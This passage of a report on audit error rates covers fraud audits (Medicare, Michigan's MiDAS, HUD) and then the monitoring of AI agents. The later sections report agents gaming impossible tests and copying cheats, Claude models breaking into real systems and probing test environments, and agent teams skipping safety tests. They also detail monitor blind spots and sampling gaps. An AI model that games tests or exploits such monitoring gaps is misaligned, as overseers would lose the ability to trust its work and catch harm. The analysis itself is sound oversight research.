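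Changing the tests makes such learning less useful. In the experiment with managers, changing the kind of evidence deterred manipulation even in divisions that auditors had not yet visited. But an office that changes its tests every year can't easily compare results from year to year, and it has to measure the error rates of each new test. As a compromise, it can keep a fixed core of tests for comparison and rotate the others.

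Evidence from outside the audited company is harder to manipulate, because the company would have to persuade its bank or its customers to lie too. This is the strongest protection against forgery, but only for the items it covers. In Ecuador, outside records limited what companies could report as revenue but not what they could report as costs. An office should therefore identify which figures it can confirm from outside and expect false entries to concentrate in the rest. If it has money for new data, the best purchase may be records that let it check some of those remaining figures, even if they produce few flags at first.

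The office can also retrain its model on recent cases, but these are mostly ones the old model flagged. The new model learns more about the fraud that the office already catches and little about the methods auditees have adopted to avoid detection. Misstatements often stay hidden for years, so a method that spreads within a year may also fall out of use before the model has examples of it. Random audits help with this too, because they produce confirmed cases that do not depend on what the model flagged. After retraining, the office should check that the model still finds older kinds of fraud, since auditees may return to them.

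An audit office that uses these defences still needs to measure adaptation. Suppose a tool raises 1,000 flags in one year and 400 in the next. Auditees may have become more honest or better at avoiding flags, and the office can use random audits to tell which. If these find errors in 2.5% of files in the first year and 1% in the second, behaviour has probably improved. If they find errors in 2.5% of files both times, auditees have learned to avoid the tool. The office would need about 1,200 random audits in each year to detect a difference of that size reliably. It can also watch for signs that take less work to find, such as many payments just under a threshold, or sudden growth in a category that nobody checks, like Chile's emergency purchases.

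### How much auditees should know

Secrecy protects a test only until auditees work out what it is. They learn a great deal from the audit itself, because auditors have to ask for documents and explain what was wrong. In Chile, the formula for choosing which public bodies to audit stayed secret, and its weights changed every year. But officials soon learned what auditors looked for during their visits, and 80% of the procurement officers surveyed had learned about the process from other public bodies. An audit office may therefore be able to keep its selection of files secret, but it should assume that auditees will learn its questions.

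Auditees also have a right to know the rules they must follow. A company needs to see a standard before it can comply with it, and an official who has to defend a purchase needs to know what was wrong with it. Protte and Mir Djawadi note that legal constraints usually prevent real audits from using undisclosed rules. They add that complicated tax law can have much the same effect as undisclosed rules on people who do not understand it, so published rules also need to be understandable.

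The office can avoid much of this conflict by publishing its rules and keeping the details of how it selects files secret. It can publish what the law requires, what evidence it accepts, what the penalties are and roughly what share of files it inspects at random. Publishing the penalties and the inspection rate strengthens deterrence, because auditees can weigh the risk only if they know about it. The office can also announce that larger claims face a higher chance of inspection, which may discourage the very large lies that students told to the unexplained algorithm. It can keep secret which files it will select, the exact thresholds and which of the rotating tests it will use this year.

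Whether to publish a test depends on what an auditee can do with the knowledge. If a company learns that auditors will compare its cash balance with the bank's own record, the easiest way to pass is to report the right balance. But if it learns that the model flags payments above €10,000, it can split larger payments into amounts below that limit. A test that publication would ruin usually detects a sign of fraud rather than the fraud itself. Such tests can still be worth using for a time, but the audit office should expect them to become less effective. The problem is worse when the auditee is an AI system whose training rewards it for passing.

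When the auditor has already found a discrepancy, it is harder to decide whether to show the firm the figure. An honest firm needs to see the figure to dispute it, since a customer's record may be wrong, but a dishonest firm will admit that amount and no more. The office can first ask for a correction without giving its figure, then disclose the figure before it decides anything. Honest firms can then still object, and if a firm admits only a third of the amount, the auditors have a reason to examine its other accounts. In Ecuador, firms were no less likely to respond when the notice left out the figure, although the rounds of notices also differed in other ways.

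If a test must stay secret, the office could let an independent reviewer examine it on behalf of the auditees. The reviewer could check how many false positives the test produces and whether it burdens small firms or particular regions more than others. To answer an accusation, an individual auditee would still need to see the evidence in its own file.

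## Acting on findings and correcting wrong ones

Once a reviewer has approved a finding, the auditor presents it to the auditee. The auditee may accept it, argue for a different figure or reject it, and the auditor or a government agency may then demand money or impose a penalty. Auditees often know things that the auditor and the model don't, so they can stop a false positive before it does serious harm, but only if they are willing and able to object.

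### When the auditee accepts the finding

In a company audit, the auditor proposes an adjustment and the managers decide whether to record it. *How Do Financial Executives Respond to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Estep, Griffith and MacKenzie, 2024) tests how managers react when the auditor's figure comes from AI. According to *Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?* (AI Hub for Business, 2026), a summary from the Wisconsin School of Business, the researchers gave 115 financial executives a case about a fictional company whose auditor wanted to lower the value of a patent. Some executives read that the company used human valuation specialists, and others that it used AI. The auditor's estimate also came from either a human or an AI system.

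When the company used AI, managers moved nearly 20% closer to the auditor's figure if it came from AI than if it came from a human, a difference of $1,045,391 in the patent's value. When the company used human specialists, managers found both kinds of audit evidence about equally reasonable. Estep argues in Goizueta Business School's *#Expert Research* that this happens because managers take their company's use of AI as a signal that the method is acceptable, and so think the auditor's AI is more accurate.

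Auditors in the bank experiment, by contrast, gave AI evidence less weight than human evidence. They may therefore be more hesitant to propose an adjustment based on AI evidence than some clients are to accept it.

Estep considers the managers' acceptance a good sign, because managers have a motive to keep values high. But it is good only if the auditor's figure is right, since an unjustified reduction in the patent's value would also mislead investors. The four groups differed only in who had produced the estimates, so the experiment cannot show whether managers would have resisted a mistaken estimate.

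Suppose auditors propose 100 adjustments, of which 10 are wrong. If managers successfully dispute 7 of the wrong ones, 3 errors enter the accounts. If managers successfully dispute only 4 because they trust the AI, the number of errors doubles to 6. The auditors also hear fewer objections and may conclude that their model has improved. Auditors could reduce this risk by asking managers who accept a large adjustment to explain which of their own assumptions was wrong.

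### Fraud audits in American health care

A company's managers can refuse an auditor's proposed adjustment while they dispute it. Many American health-care providers have much less power, because the government can stop paying them before they get a chance to explain.

A 2010 law required the agency that runs Medicare to adopt the Fraud Prevention System, the data analysis tool behind the audits that Koreff and colleagues studied. It combines four kinds of model. The first applies fixed rules, such as flagging claims that use a stolen Medicare number. The second detects anomalies, such as a provider that bills more services in a day than 99% of others in its region. The third detects patterns seen in past frauds, and the fourth links to known offenders, such as a shared address. Private firms under government contract then audit the providers that the system flags.

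The researchers conducted their 40 interviews between 2015 and 2019, mostly with owners and senior executives. Several interviewees gave innocent explanations for what had made their organization look suspicious:

| What looked suspicious | The provider's explanation |
|---|---|
| Many hospice patients lived longer than the expected 180 days | Doctors cannot predict death precisely, and good care had prolonged some patients' lives |
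| One provider treated patients for about 80 days on average, while the county average was about 340 | The provider avoided unnecessary services |
| Revenue rose from about $270,000 to almost $2 million in a year | The business had operated for only about four months of the first year |
| Patients came from a doctor suspected of unusual billing | The provider had no part in the doctor's billing |

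These explanations may not all be true, but an auditor could have investigated them. The start-up's opening date, for example, would have been easy to check. When its chief executive asked what growth rate was normal, the auditor replied that there was no published figure and that the growth was "just higher than expected", which left the provider unable to see the comparison or dispute it.

The auditors often suspended payments on the basis of a statistical result alone. One owner recalled that the auditors reviewed every claim before payment and warned that the reviews could continue for four years or forever. A provider that earns half its income from Medicare could lose that half while it waits. Interviewees at more than three quarters of the organizations either knew of several providers that had gone bankrupt during an audit or had feared bankruptcy themselves.

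The providers in the study that went bankrupt or sold their business after an audit were all small or family-owned. One chief executive alleged that large companies keep several Medicare registrations and, when auditors target one, move its patients to another. If so, the audits may do the least harm to the companies with the most resources, whether or not those companies are honest.

The researchers write that penalties often fall by 95% to 100% once a case reaches a court ruling, but they don't give the number of cases. The figure also excludes providers that closed or settled before a ruling, so it cannot show what share of all findings were wrong.

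Pressure to look normal can change how honest providers treat patients, and specialists face the most pressure. One hospice had to turn some patients away after auditors treated its long average stay as a sign of fraud. A provider with unusually low costs could avoid suspicion by spending more.

Official reports put the system's savings at $3.30 for every dollar spent in 2012 and $11.50 in 2015, but these figures include projected savings. Counting only actual savings, Koreff and colleagues calculate a return of $0.51 in 2012 and $1.08 in 2015, about 9% of the reported figure for 2015. Some projected savings are reasonable to include, since stopping a fraudulent provider prevents future false claims. But if an honest provider goes bankrupt, the payments it no longer receives are not savings from fraud prevention.

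The government has a strong case for using data to look for fraud. It won or negotiated more than $2.3 billion in health-care fraud judgments and settlements in fiscal year 2018. The auditors' analysis also exposed suspicious patterns that would be hard to see in a single claim. At WakeMed, a hospital group, many patients classified as inpatients had not stayed overnight. Some interviewees agreed that the system had caught real fraudsters and were glad they were closed down.

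The interviews mainly give the audited side's view. Koreff and colleagues point out that the interviewees spoke well of other government auditors, which suggests that they did not simply resent being audited. But those other audits may have threatened them less. The government refused repeated requests to disclose how its models worked, so the researchers could not test the system's accuracy or determine whether it used AI.

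### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Better figures on wrong findings come from Michigan, where a state agency rechecked its own decisions. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment insurance agency used a computer system called MiDAS to decide whether people claiming benefits had committed fraud. In many cases, no person reviewed the decision. MiDAS used rules, not a language model, and judged individuals instead of organizations, but it is relevant to automated audits because it turned flags directly into penalties.

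An early review covered 22,427 of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged as fraud. Reviewers found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for people who had received a fraud penalty and not appealed:

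| Who made the original decision | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The agency reversed about 44,100 of 62,784 fraud findings, or 70%, and had to refund more than $20.8 million. The 70% is a share of those findings, so it does not mean that MiDAS wrongly accused 70% of all people who claimed benefits.

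The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS may have been fairly good at finding overpayments, but an overpayment alone is not evidence of intent, since it can also happen when a person misunderstands a form or an employer reports wages incorrectly.

Many other reversals resulted from a faulty calculation. Employers reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency averaged them over all the weeks in it. Suppose someone earned $800 a week for six weeks, lost their job and claimed benefits for the other seven. Averaging spreads the $4,800 over 13 weeks, so the person appears to have earned $369 in each week they claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor later told the agency to stop using this method as proof that somebody had worked.

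People who worked on the cases did not reliably catch the mistake. Government Technology reports that people had done some of the work on about 28,000 of the cases under review. By May 2017, the agency had rechecked 14,454 cases in this group and reversed 6,872 of them. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment insurance agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), averaged wages caused 72% of the reversals. An investigator who follows the same faulty rule as the computer will often make the same mistake.

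The lower reversal rate for cases with an investigator suggests that the investigators helped. But the agency did not refer cases at random, so differences between the cases may explain part of the gap.

Appeals corrected few of the errors. Only 4,955 cases ended in an appeal, about 7% of the fraud findings in the final figures, partly because many people did not know in time that they had to appeal. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency's notices inadequate. The auditor also found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding confirmed. That low rate should have led the agency to check the cases nobody had appealed.

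MiDAS also made it easy to reopen old cases. A state lawyer disclosed in court that the agency had used it to search for fraud in claims going back another six years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*. A language model would make such searches easier still, but people accused years later may no longer have the payslips they need to defend themselves.

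### A plan to check every grant payment

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) wants to use AI to check grantees' spending on a much larger scale, with the stated aim of eliminating waste, fraud and abuse. HUD gives grantees about $77 billion a year, and its acting chief financial officer, Irving Dennis, told senators in July 2026 that it does not know how grantees spend the money. Dennis wants an invoice or contract for every payment a grantee makes to a supplier, according to FedScoop's *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns* (2026).

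HUD has reasons to want better information. Its inspector general's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Report* (2025) lists fraud and grant management among the department's four most pressing challenges. Grantees could choose to submit data daily, weekly, monthly or quarterly, and HUD says the new records would eventually replace some existing reporting.

Dennis called a pilot with 10 grantees a "great success", but HUD has not published the results. PolicyRisk's *HUD Tests New Online Tool to Curb Grant Program Fraud* (2025) notes that participation was voluntary. Volunteers may keep better records than other grantees, so even good results would not show how well the tool handles incomplete invoices.

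HUD planned to launch the tool on 30 September 2026. By early December, no news outlet had reported that HUD had launched it or dropped the plan.

Housing and technology experts told FedScoop that small grantees might not be able to afford to contest AI errors, and that officials could use the tool for political ends. Hanes (2026), in *HUD is Planning on Hobbling Federal Financial Assistance for Housing*, adds that invoices and payroll records could expose sensitive information about domestic violence survivors and other vulnerable people. Hanes also notes that HUD has not explained how it would handle false positives.

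HUD estimates that the reporting would cost 30,000 grantees a total of $8.8 million a year, or about $294 each. According to Hanes, that estimate assumes six hours of work per grantee. Suppose a grantee makes 1,000 legitimate payments a year and the tool wrongly flags 1% of them. If each of the 10 false flags takes two hours to answer, the grantee needs another 20 hours, more than three times the original estimate. A large organization can give this work to its finance department, but a small charity may have to take someone away from helping tenants.

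HUD also needs people to read the answers, but its staff shrank by 29% in 2025, according to FedScoop's *Watchdog links HUD workforce cuts to delayed tech services* (2026). If the remaining staff cannot keep up with the flags, honest grantees may wait a long time to be cleared.

Delays can harm a grantee even if it eventually receives all its money. In 2025, the US health department began to review requests for grant payments through a new system. GAO's *Grants Management*, released in December 2026, reports that at two of the department's agencies, the median processing time was one day for requests outside the new review and two or three days for those that went through it. At one agency, 7,052 payments took more than a week in 2025, up from 578 in 2024. The agencies used AI to screen grants and applications, but GAO does not attribute the payment delays to AI. HUD's tool would collect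 evidence of what grantees have spent, so it would cause similar delays only if HUD withheld later payments because of a flag.

### Reasons and human decisions

These cases suggest several safeguards, although none of the studies tested them together. The first is to give auditees reasons they can check. "Unusual growth" is too vague to answer. A useful notice would give the growth rate, the period, the businesses used for comparison and the records behind the figures. The start-up could then have replied that it had been open for only part of the first year.

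A notice should also explain what evidence would change the auditor's mind and how long the auditee has to provide it. If a language model helped produce the finding, the notice should cite the source documents, not just the model's summary. The auditor may have to withhold some evidence to protect a witness or a live criminal investigation, but can still show it to an independent reviewer.

The second safeguard is to require a human decision before any sanction. In the earlier ledger example, a system that automatically punished every supplier flagged at the strictest threshold would punish 100 innocent suppliers to catch 40 dishonest ones. A precision far too low to justify a penalty can still justify an investigation, because a sanction harms an innocent auditee much more than an investigation does.

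Whoever decides whether to act on a finding needs enough time, access to the original evidence and the authority to reject the finding. They should also question the rule behind the finding, as Michigan's experience shows. If the decision involves fraud, they should look for separate evidence of intent and, if they find none, treat the case as an error to correct.

Suspending payments should count as a sanction, whatever the agency calls it, and should usually wait for a full investigation. There are exceptions, such as when a company is about to move stolen money abroad. A person could then approve a temporary hold on the disputed amount, with a short deadline for a full review, instead of stopping all payments to the company.

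### Who pays for an appeal

An auditee can have a right to appeal and still find it too expensive to use. Let *s* be the amount at stake, *w* the chance of winning and *a* the cost of the appeal. If the auditee pays the cost whatever the outcome, appealing is worthwhile on average only when:

*ws* > *a*

Suppose a charity faces a wrongful demand for $2,000 and has a 90% chance of winning an appeal. It should appeal only if the appeal would cost less than the expected saving of $1,800. If a lawyer and an accountant would cost $3,000, the charity would do better to pay the demand, even though it does not owe the money.

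The audit office could instead pay the costs of every successful appeal. The auditee then bears them only if it loses, and the condition becomes:

*ws* > (1 − *w*)*a*

The charity would now appeal at any cost below $18,000. The change does much less to encourage weak appeals. An auditee with only a 10% chance of winning would appeal at a cost of up to $222, compared with $200 before.

This rule also gives the office a financial reason to avoid wrong findings. However, it might lead an office with a tight budget to drop difficult but justified cases. A separate appeals fund would reduce that risk, but it would weaken the incentive unless the office had to contribute to it.

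A refund may come too late for an organization that can't afford to start an appeal. The office could offer a free first review by someone not involved in the original decision, and pay a fixed amount towards expert help in larger cases. It should also delay collecting disputed money during an appeal, as the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency has done with fraud findings. Appeals need deadlines for both sides, because dishonest auditees can use the delay to put off paying, and a health-care provider whose payments are suspended for several years may be bankrupt by the time it wins.

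### Publishing how often findings are wrong

An audit office should publish how many findings it made, how many auditees appealed and how many findings it or a court reversed. If it reports only the money recovered, wrong findings look like successes until someone overturns them. The office should subtract refunds and the cost of appeals from the savings it reports, and list projected savings separately.

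The share of appeals that succeed is not enough to estimate how many findings are wrong. Suppose an office makes 1,000 findings, and auditees appeal 50 of them and win 40. The reversal rate is 80% of appeals but only 4% of findings, and we still don't know how many of the other 950 findings are wrong. The auditees who appeal may have the strongest cases, or just the most money.

An audit office can estimate how many of its unappealed findings are wrong by asking independent reviewers to re-examine a random sample of them. If the reviewers find that 60 out of 200 are wrong, the error rate among all unappealed findings is probably between 24% and 37%. Without such a check, an office could lower its published reversal rate simply by making appeals harder.

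The office should publish separate figures for large and small auditees, and for decisions with and without a full human investigation. If small grantees rarely appeal but random checks show that findings against them are wrong as often as findings against large ones, the cost of appealing is a likely reason they appeal so rarely.

A successful appeal should also lead the office to look for the same mistake elsewhere. In Michigan, the agency could search for other cases in which it had averaged quarterly wages. Such a search is harder with a language model, because it may misread a clause in one contract and interpret the same clause correctly in another. The office needs to keep the documents, model version and instructions behind each finding so that it can find similar cases and have people review them. It should then correct any wrong findings without waiting for each auditee to appeal.

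## Using models to monitor AI agents at work

Companies also have to check the work of AI agents, which can write code, change files and send messages much faster than people can follow. They can use a *monitor*, a system that watches an agent's actions or written reasoning and flags possible problems. Although what is being audited is now software, someone still has to choose the threshold for a flag, investigate the flags and avoid stopping too much innocent work.

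### How a monitor works

An agent usually writes some reasoning and then issues a command, for example to delete a folder. The monitor, often another language model, receives this text with instructions on what to look for and scores how suspicious the step is. If the score is above a set threshold, the software either blocks the command before it runs or lets it run and sends the record to a person afterwards.

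Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest raises 9 true flags and about 1,000 false ones. Its precision is 0.9%, the same as at the medium threshold in the ledger example. The monitor's false-positive rate is ten times lower than it was there, but precision is no higher because harmful actions are also ten times rarer than fraudulent entries were.

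At five minutes per flag, reviewing each day's flags takes 84 hours of staff time, or about nine hours for each harmful action reviewers find. That may be a good use of their time if the action would have exposed customers' data, but not if it would have deleted a file that has a backup.

### Error rates of monitors in use

In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gives figures for the monitors that check, after the fact, how its own staff use AI agents. One reads only what the agent writes, including its reasoning, and flags 1.2% of the traffic. Another also reads the prompts the agent received. The table shows how often this second monitor raised a flag.

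| Material | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Invented transcripts of dangerous behaviour | 100% |
| Test tasks in which the agent also pursued a hidden harmful goal | 94% to 97% |
| A set of 20 difficult cases | 87% |
| The same cases after a long stretch of harmless text | 63% |
| Real transcripts of reckless or insecure behaviour | 5 of 7 |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 1% |

The monitor did worse on real transcripts than on invented ones, as one might expect from other tests with planted errors. With seven cases, however, its true detection rate could be from about 29% to 96%. The drop from 87% to 63% suggests that harmless material can hide a problem from a model. Irrelevant evidence similarly weakened auditors' assessments of fraud risk.

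The last row is the share of all traffic flagged, which is close to the false-positive rate only if nearly all of the traffic is innocent, as is likely. A false-positive rate of 1% would be much lower than the 19% that rule-based tests had on innocent journal entries in *AuditCopilot*, but higher than the best language model's 0.2%. However, 1% of the entries in that study were anomalies. If only 10 of a million daily actions are harmful, a false-positive rate of 1% produces about 10,000 false flags a day and a precision of 0.09%.

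An earlier version of the monitor flagged 0.3% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic then let it reason in writing before reaching a verdict. Detection rose from 92% to 100% on the invented transcripts, but the monitor flagged about three times as much ordinary traffic.

Anthropic therefore runs a second stage, which removes common kinds of false positive and drops 95% of the flags. Another tool summarizes the rest and selects the most worrying cases, and researchers read about 50 a week. At the volume in the example, the second stage would leave about 500 flags a day, or 3,500 a week, so researchers who read 50 of them would depend heavily on the tool's selection.

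The second stage can also discard real problems. Anthropic tested it by hiding five transcripts of staged misbehaviour in a day's traffic, and it passed on four. In actual use, Claude Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the second stage focuses on more dangerous behaviour. Anthropic also acknowledges that it regularly changes the filters without measuring how many real problems each new version discards.

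Coverage is another limit. In the most common agent software, the monitor that reads prompts examines a random 25% of the steps in which an agent acts, plus everything the other monitor flags. If an agent takes ten actions, the sample has a 94% chance of including at least one. This helps catch an agent that misbehaves repeatedly, but a single harmful action has only a 25% chance of being sampled. Anthropic expects a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, to attack more than once if it attacks at all.

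The monitors run on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from the same developer as the agent, so the two may share blind spots. Anthropic found no sign that a model covers for another copy of itself in a few invented scenarios, but says these were probably not very realistic. To check its separate training monitors, researchers also spent tens of hours reading transcripts, some of them chosen without a model's help, and found few important problems that the monitors had missed. However, a random sample of transcripts, like a random sample of ledger entries, is unlikely to include a rare problem.

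### Flags and permission requests that people wave through

Anthropic has also had trouble getting people to act on flags. It uses automated monitors to check training environments, the simulated tasks in which its models learn. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), human reviewers sometimes dismissed flagged environments as false positives, which left flawed ones in use for longer. The company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make the flags more precise. Auditors become less willing to follow up on flags when false positives are common, so stricter criteria alone may not be enough.

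Many agents can also ask for permission before they act, and a person then approves or rejects each request, much as an auditor accepts or rejects a model's draft. A high approval rate is not enough to show over-reliance, because even a careful person would be expected to approve most requests. Suppose an employee receives 200 requests a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful. The employee will see a harmful request about once every 500 working days, so someone who reads every request will approve almost all of them, as will someone who clicks "yes" without looking.

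Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to see how well people oversee agents' actions. A figure on approvals would be informative only if it showed what happens when a request is harmful. A company could measure this by planting a few harmful requests, as an audit office can plant errors in a model's drafts, and counting how many of the requests people refuse. It would first have to make sure that approving them has no effect.

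As with a model's drafts, refusing an agent's request should take no more effort than approving it. A person who refuses often has to explain what the agent should do instead, while approval lets the work continue.

Asking people for permission less often would help more. If the agent in the earlier example needs permission only for actions the monitor flags, people see about 1,000 requests a day instead of 1,000,000, and the share of harmful ones rises from 0.001% to 0.9%. But a careful person would still approve more than 99 out of 100 requests, and might stop reading them after a few weeks.

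### Decisions in seconds

An auditor usually examines a payment weeks after it was made and has time to ask for documents. An agent can delete a database or send private files to a stranger within seconds, and a later review cannot undo that. The comparison with auditing is weaker here because the monitor has to act on its own flag before anyone has investigated it.

Anthropic introduced a monitor of this kind after Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. If an agent aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

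False positives are far more disruptive when a monitor blocks actions than when it flags them for later review. Suppose a task takes 500 actions and the monitor flags 0.1% of innocent actions. The chance that it stops an innocent task is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it would stop more than 99% of innocent tasks. To stop no more than 1% of them, the rate would have to be about 0.002% per action. A threshold that works well for a weekly review could therefore make the same monitor useless for blocking.

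A company can reduce this problem by blocking only actions it can't reverse and reviewing the rest later. It can also have a slower, more accurate model check each flagged action before the software ends the task. Pausing an agent does less harm than holding up a supplier's payment, which can bankrupt the supplier, but the person who needs the agent's work may lose an afternoon.

### Records that can be replayed

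In other ways, an agent is much easier to audit than an organization. A company can keep a complete transcript of everything the agent received, wrote and did, and run a new test on old transcripts whenever it discovers a new kind of problem.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for incidents in cybersecurity tests. The models in those tests were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later realized that this search had missed some tests with internet access, and found a fourth incident from about seven months earlier.

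Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first test flagged 9.2 million that had signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. At five minutes per transcript, human review would have taken about 767,000 hours. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but Anthropic already knew what those four looked like, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the search would detect an unfamiliar kind of incident.

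Researchers can also restart a model from a point in its transcript and change one detail, such as whether the prompt mentions internet access. They can repeat this many times to see what caused the behaviour. An auditor cannot rerun a company's past with one detail changed. Anthropic is using such reruns to investigate whether the models had identified the systems they attacked as real.

Monitoring agents depends on complete records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, for eleven months, a setting meant only for internal use switched off both the safety filters and the logging on conversations between Claude and about 50,000 outside contractors. These were chats, not agents at work, but the same mistake could leave an agent's monitor with nothing to read. A company should therefore check regularly that the number of stored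 transcripts matches the number of tasks its agents ran.

### When cheating spreads between agents

The calculations above treat harmful actions as independent. But agents that work in teams read each other's work, so one agent's misconduct can influence the rest. Vaid (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80% of which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

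Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code was faulty, so no correct program could pass it. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at specific tests, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could open a shared record of their teammates' code. Software marked code in this record as "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

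Some agents cheated after seeing an earlier cheat in the record, even when it had been caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. In another, where the cheat had first been accepted, a note that an audit had reversed that decision and penalized the cheat reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Vaid offers two explanations. The "accepted" label may act as permission, which would explain why agents copied the same code more often with the label than without it. The cheat also shows agents how to pass a test that they can't pass honestly, which would explain why many copied it even after a rejection. If the second explanation is right, a monitor should remove a rejected cheat from the shared record and not just label it, though Vaid did not test this.

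Warnings worked much better before the record had accepted a cheat. When an honest agent warned its teammates in a chat, 20% of them cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record had already accepted it. A monitor that reviews work once a week would usually be too late.

Cheating also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time. Restarting the affected agents after an incident may therefore be safer than correcting them and letting them continue.

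In networks of 256 agents, where no agent's work had a label, a single planted cheat was enough to make cheating spread. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends strongly on the task.

Whether cheating spreads also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an older Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may not hold in other settings. The experiments covered only programming problems with an impossible test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The results are good evidence that cheating can spread, but they can't show how often it does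 in companies.

Contagion can also make a monitor look better, because precision rises as harmful behaviour becomes more common. In the example, the monitor has a precision of 0.9% when 10 in 1,000,000 actions are harmful. If harmful behaviour spreads until 1% of actions are harmful, the monitor's precision rises to 90%. A company that tracks only precision might conclude that its monitor has improved. Companies should investigate any sudden rise in flags, especially if the flagged agents share files or messages.

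### Why teams of agents check less

A team can also do harm without any agent breaking a rule. In an experiment from *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), Claude models had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting the first goal meant catching at least 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients, which costs at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

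The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 1 to 5 points for two other models. In a second task, building a system to recommend news without spreading misinformation, Claude Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A company therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from a team's results on another task.

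The researchers had another model read the transcripts to find out what had gone wrong. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, less likely to discover that it harmed patients, and less likely to fix the problem if they did. Each agent mostly kept to its own part. When the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, the gap in the sepsis task shrank by 84%. This supports their explanation, *diffusion of responsibility*, in which everyone leaves a problem to someone else. The evidence was weaker for the news task, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

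Agents in teams were less inclined to act on a problem, like the auditors who inherited a colleague's charts. Many also never ran the test that would have revealed the problem. A monitor that scores one agent's actions at a time would probably not flag this, since each programming agent did its assigned work and the harm came from nobody running the test.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. It worked better when the manager named one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the whole system and authorized to change any file. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with written safety requirements, but in the news task even this closed only part of the gap for Claude Opus 4.6.

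The study tested only Claude models, and its standard was the choice a single agent would make, which may be wrong. Still, its remedy is easy to copy. A company could assign one agent to test the finished product and have the monitor flag any transcript that contains no such test.

### An outside review of one company's monitoring

Most figures on Anthropic's monitors come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Its supporting claims include that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm.

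METR, an organization that evaluates AI models and their risks, examined this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. But METR agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that a higher risk would have come to light. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

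METR agrees that the risk is low, on the grounds that models are not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. If that is right, the risk will rise as models improve unless the monitoring improves too.

The review was much more limited than a financial audit. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which is like judging a company's accounts without seeing its invoices. Anthropic could also veto publication or remove any part, which is hard to reconcile with an auditor's independence, although it removed nothing and METR changed none of its own conclusions.

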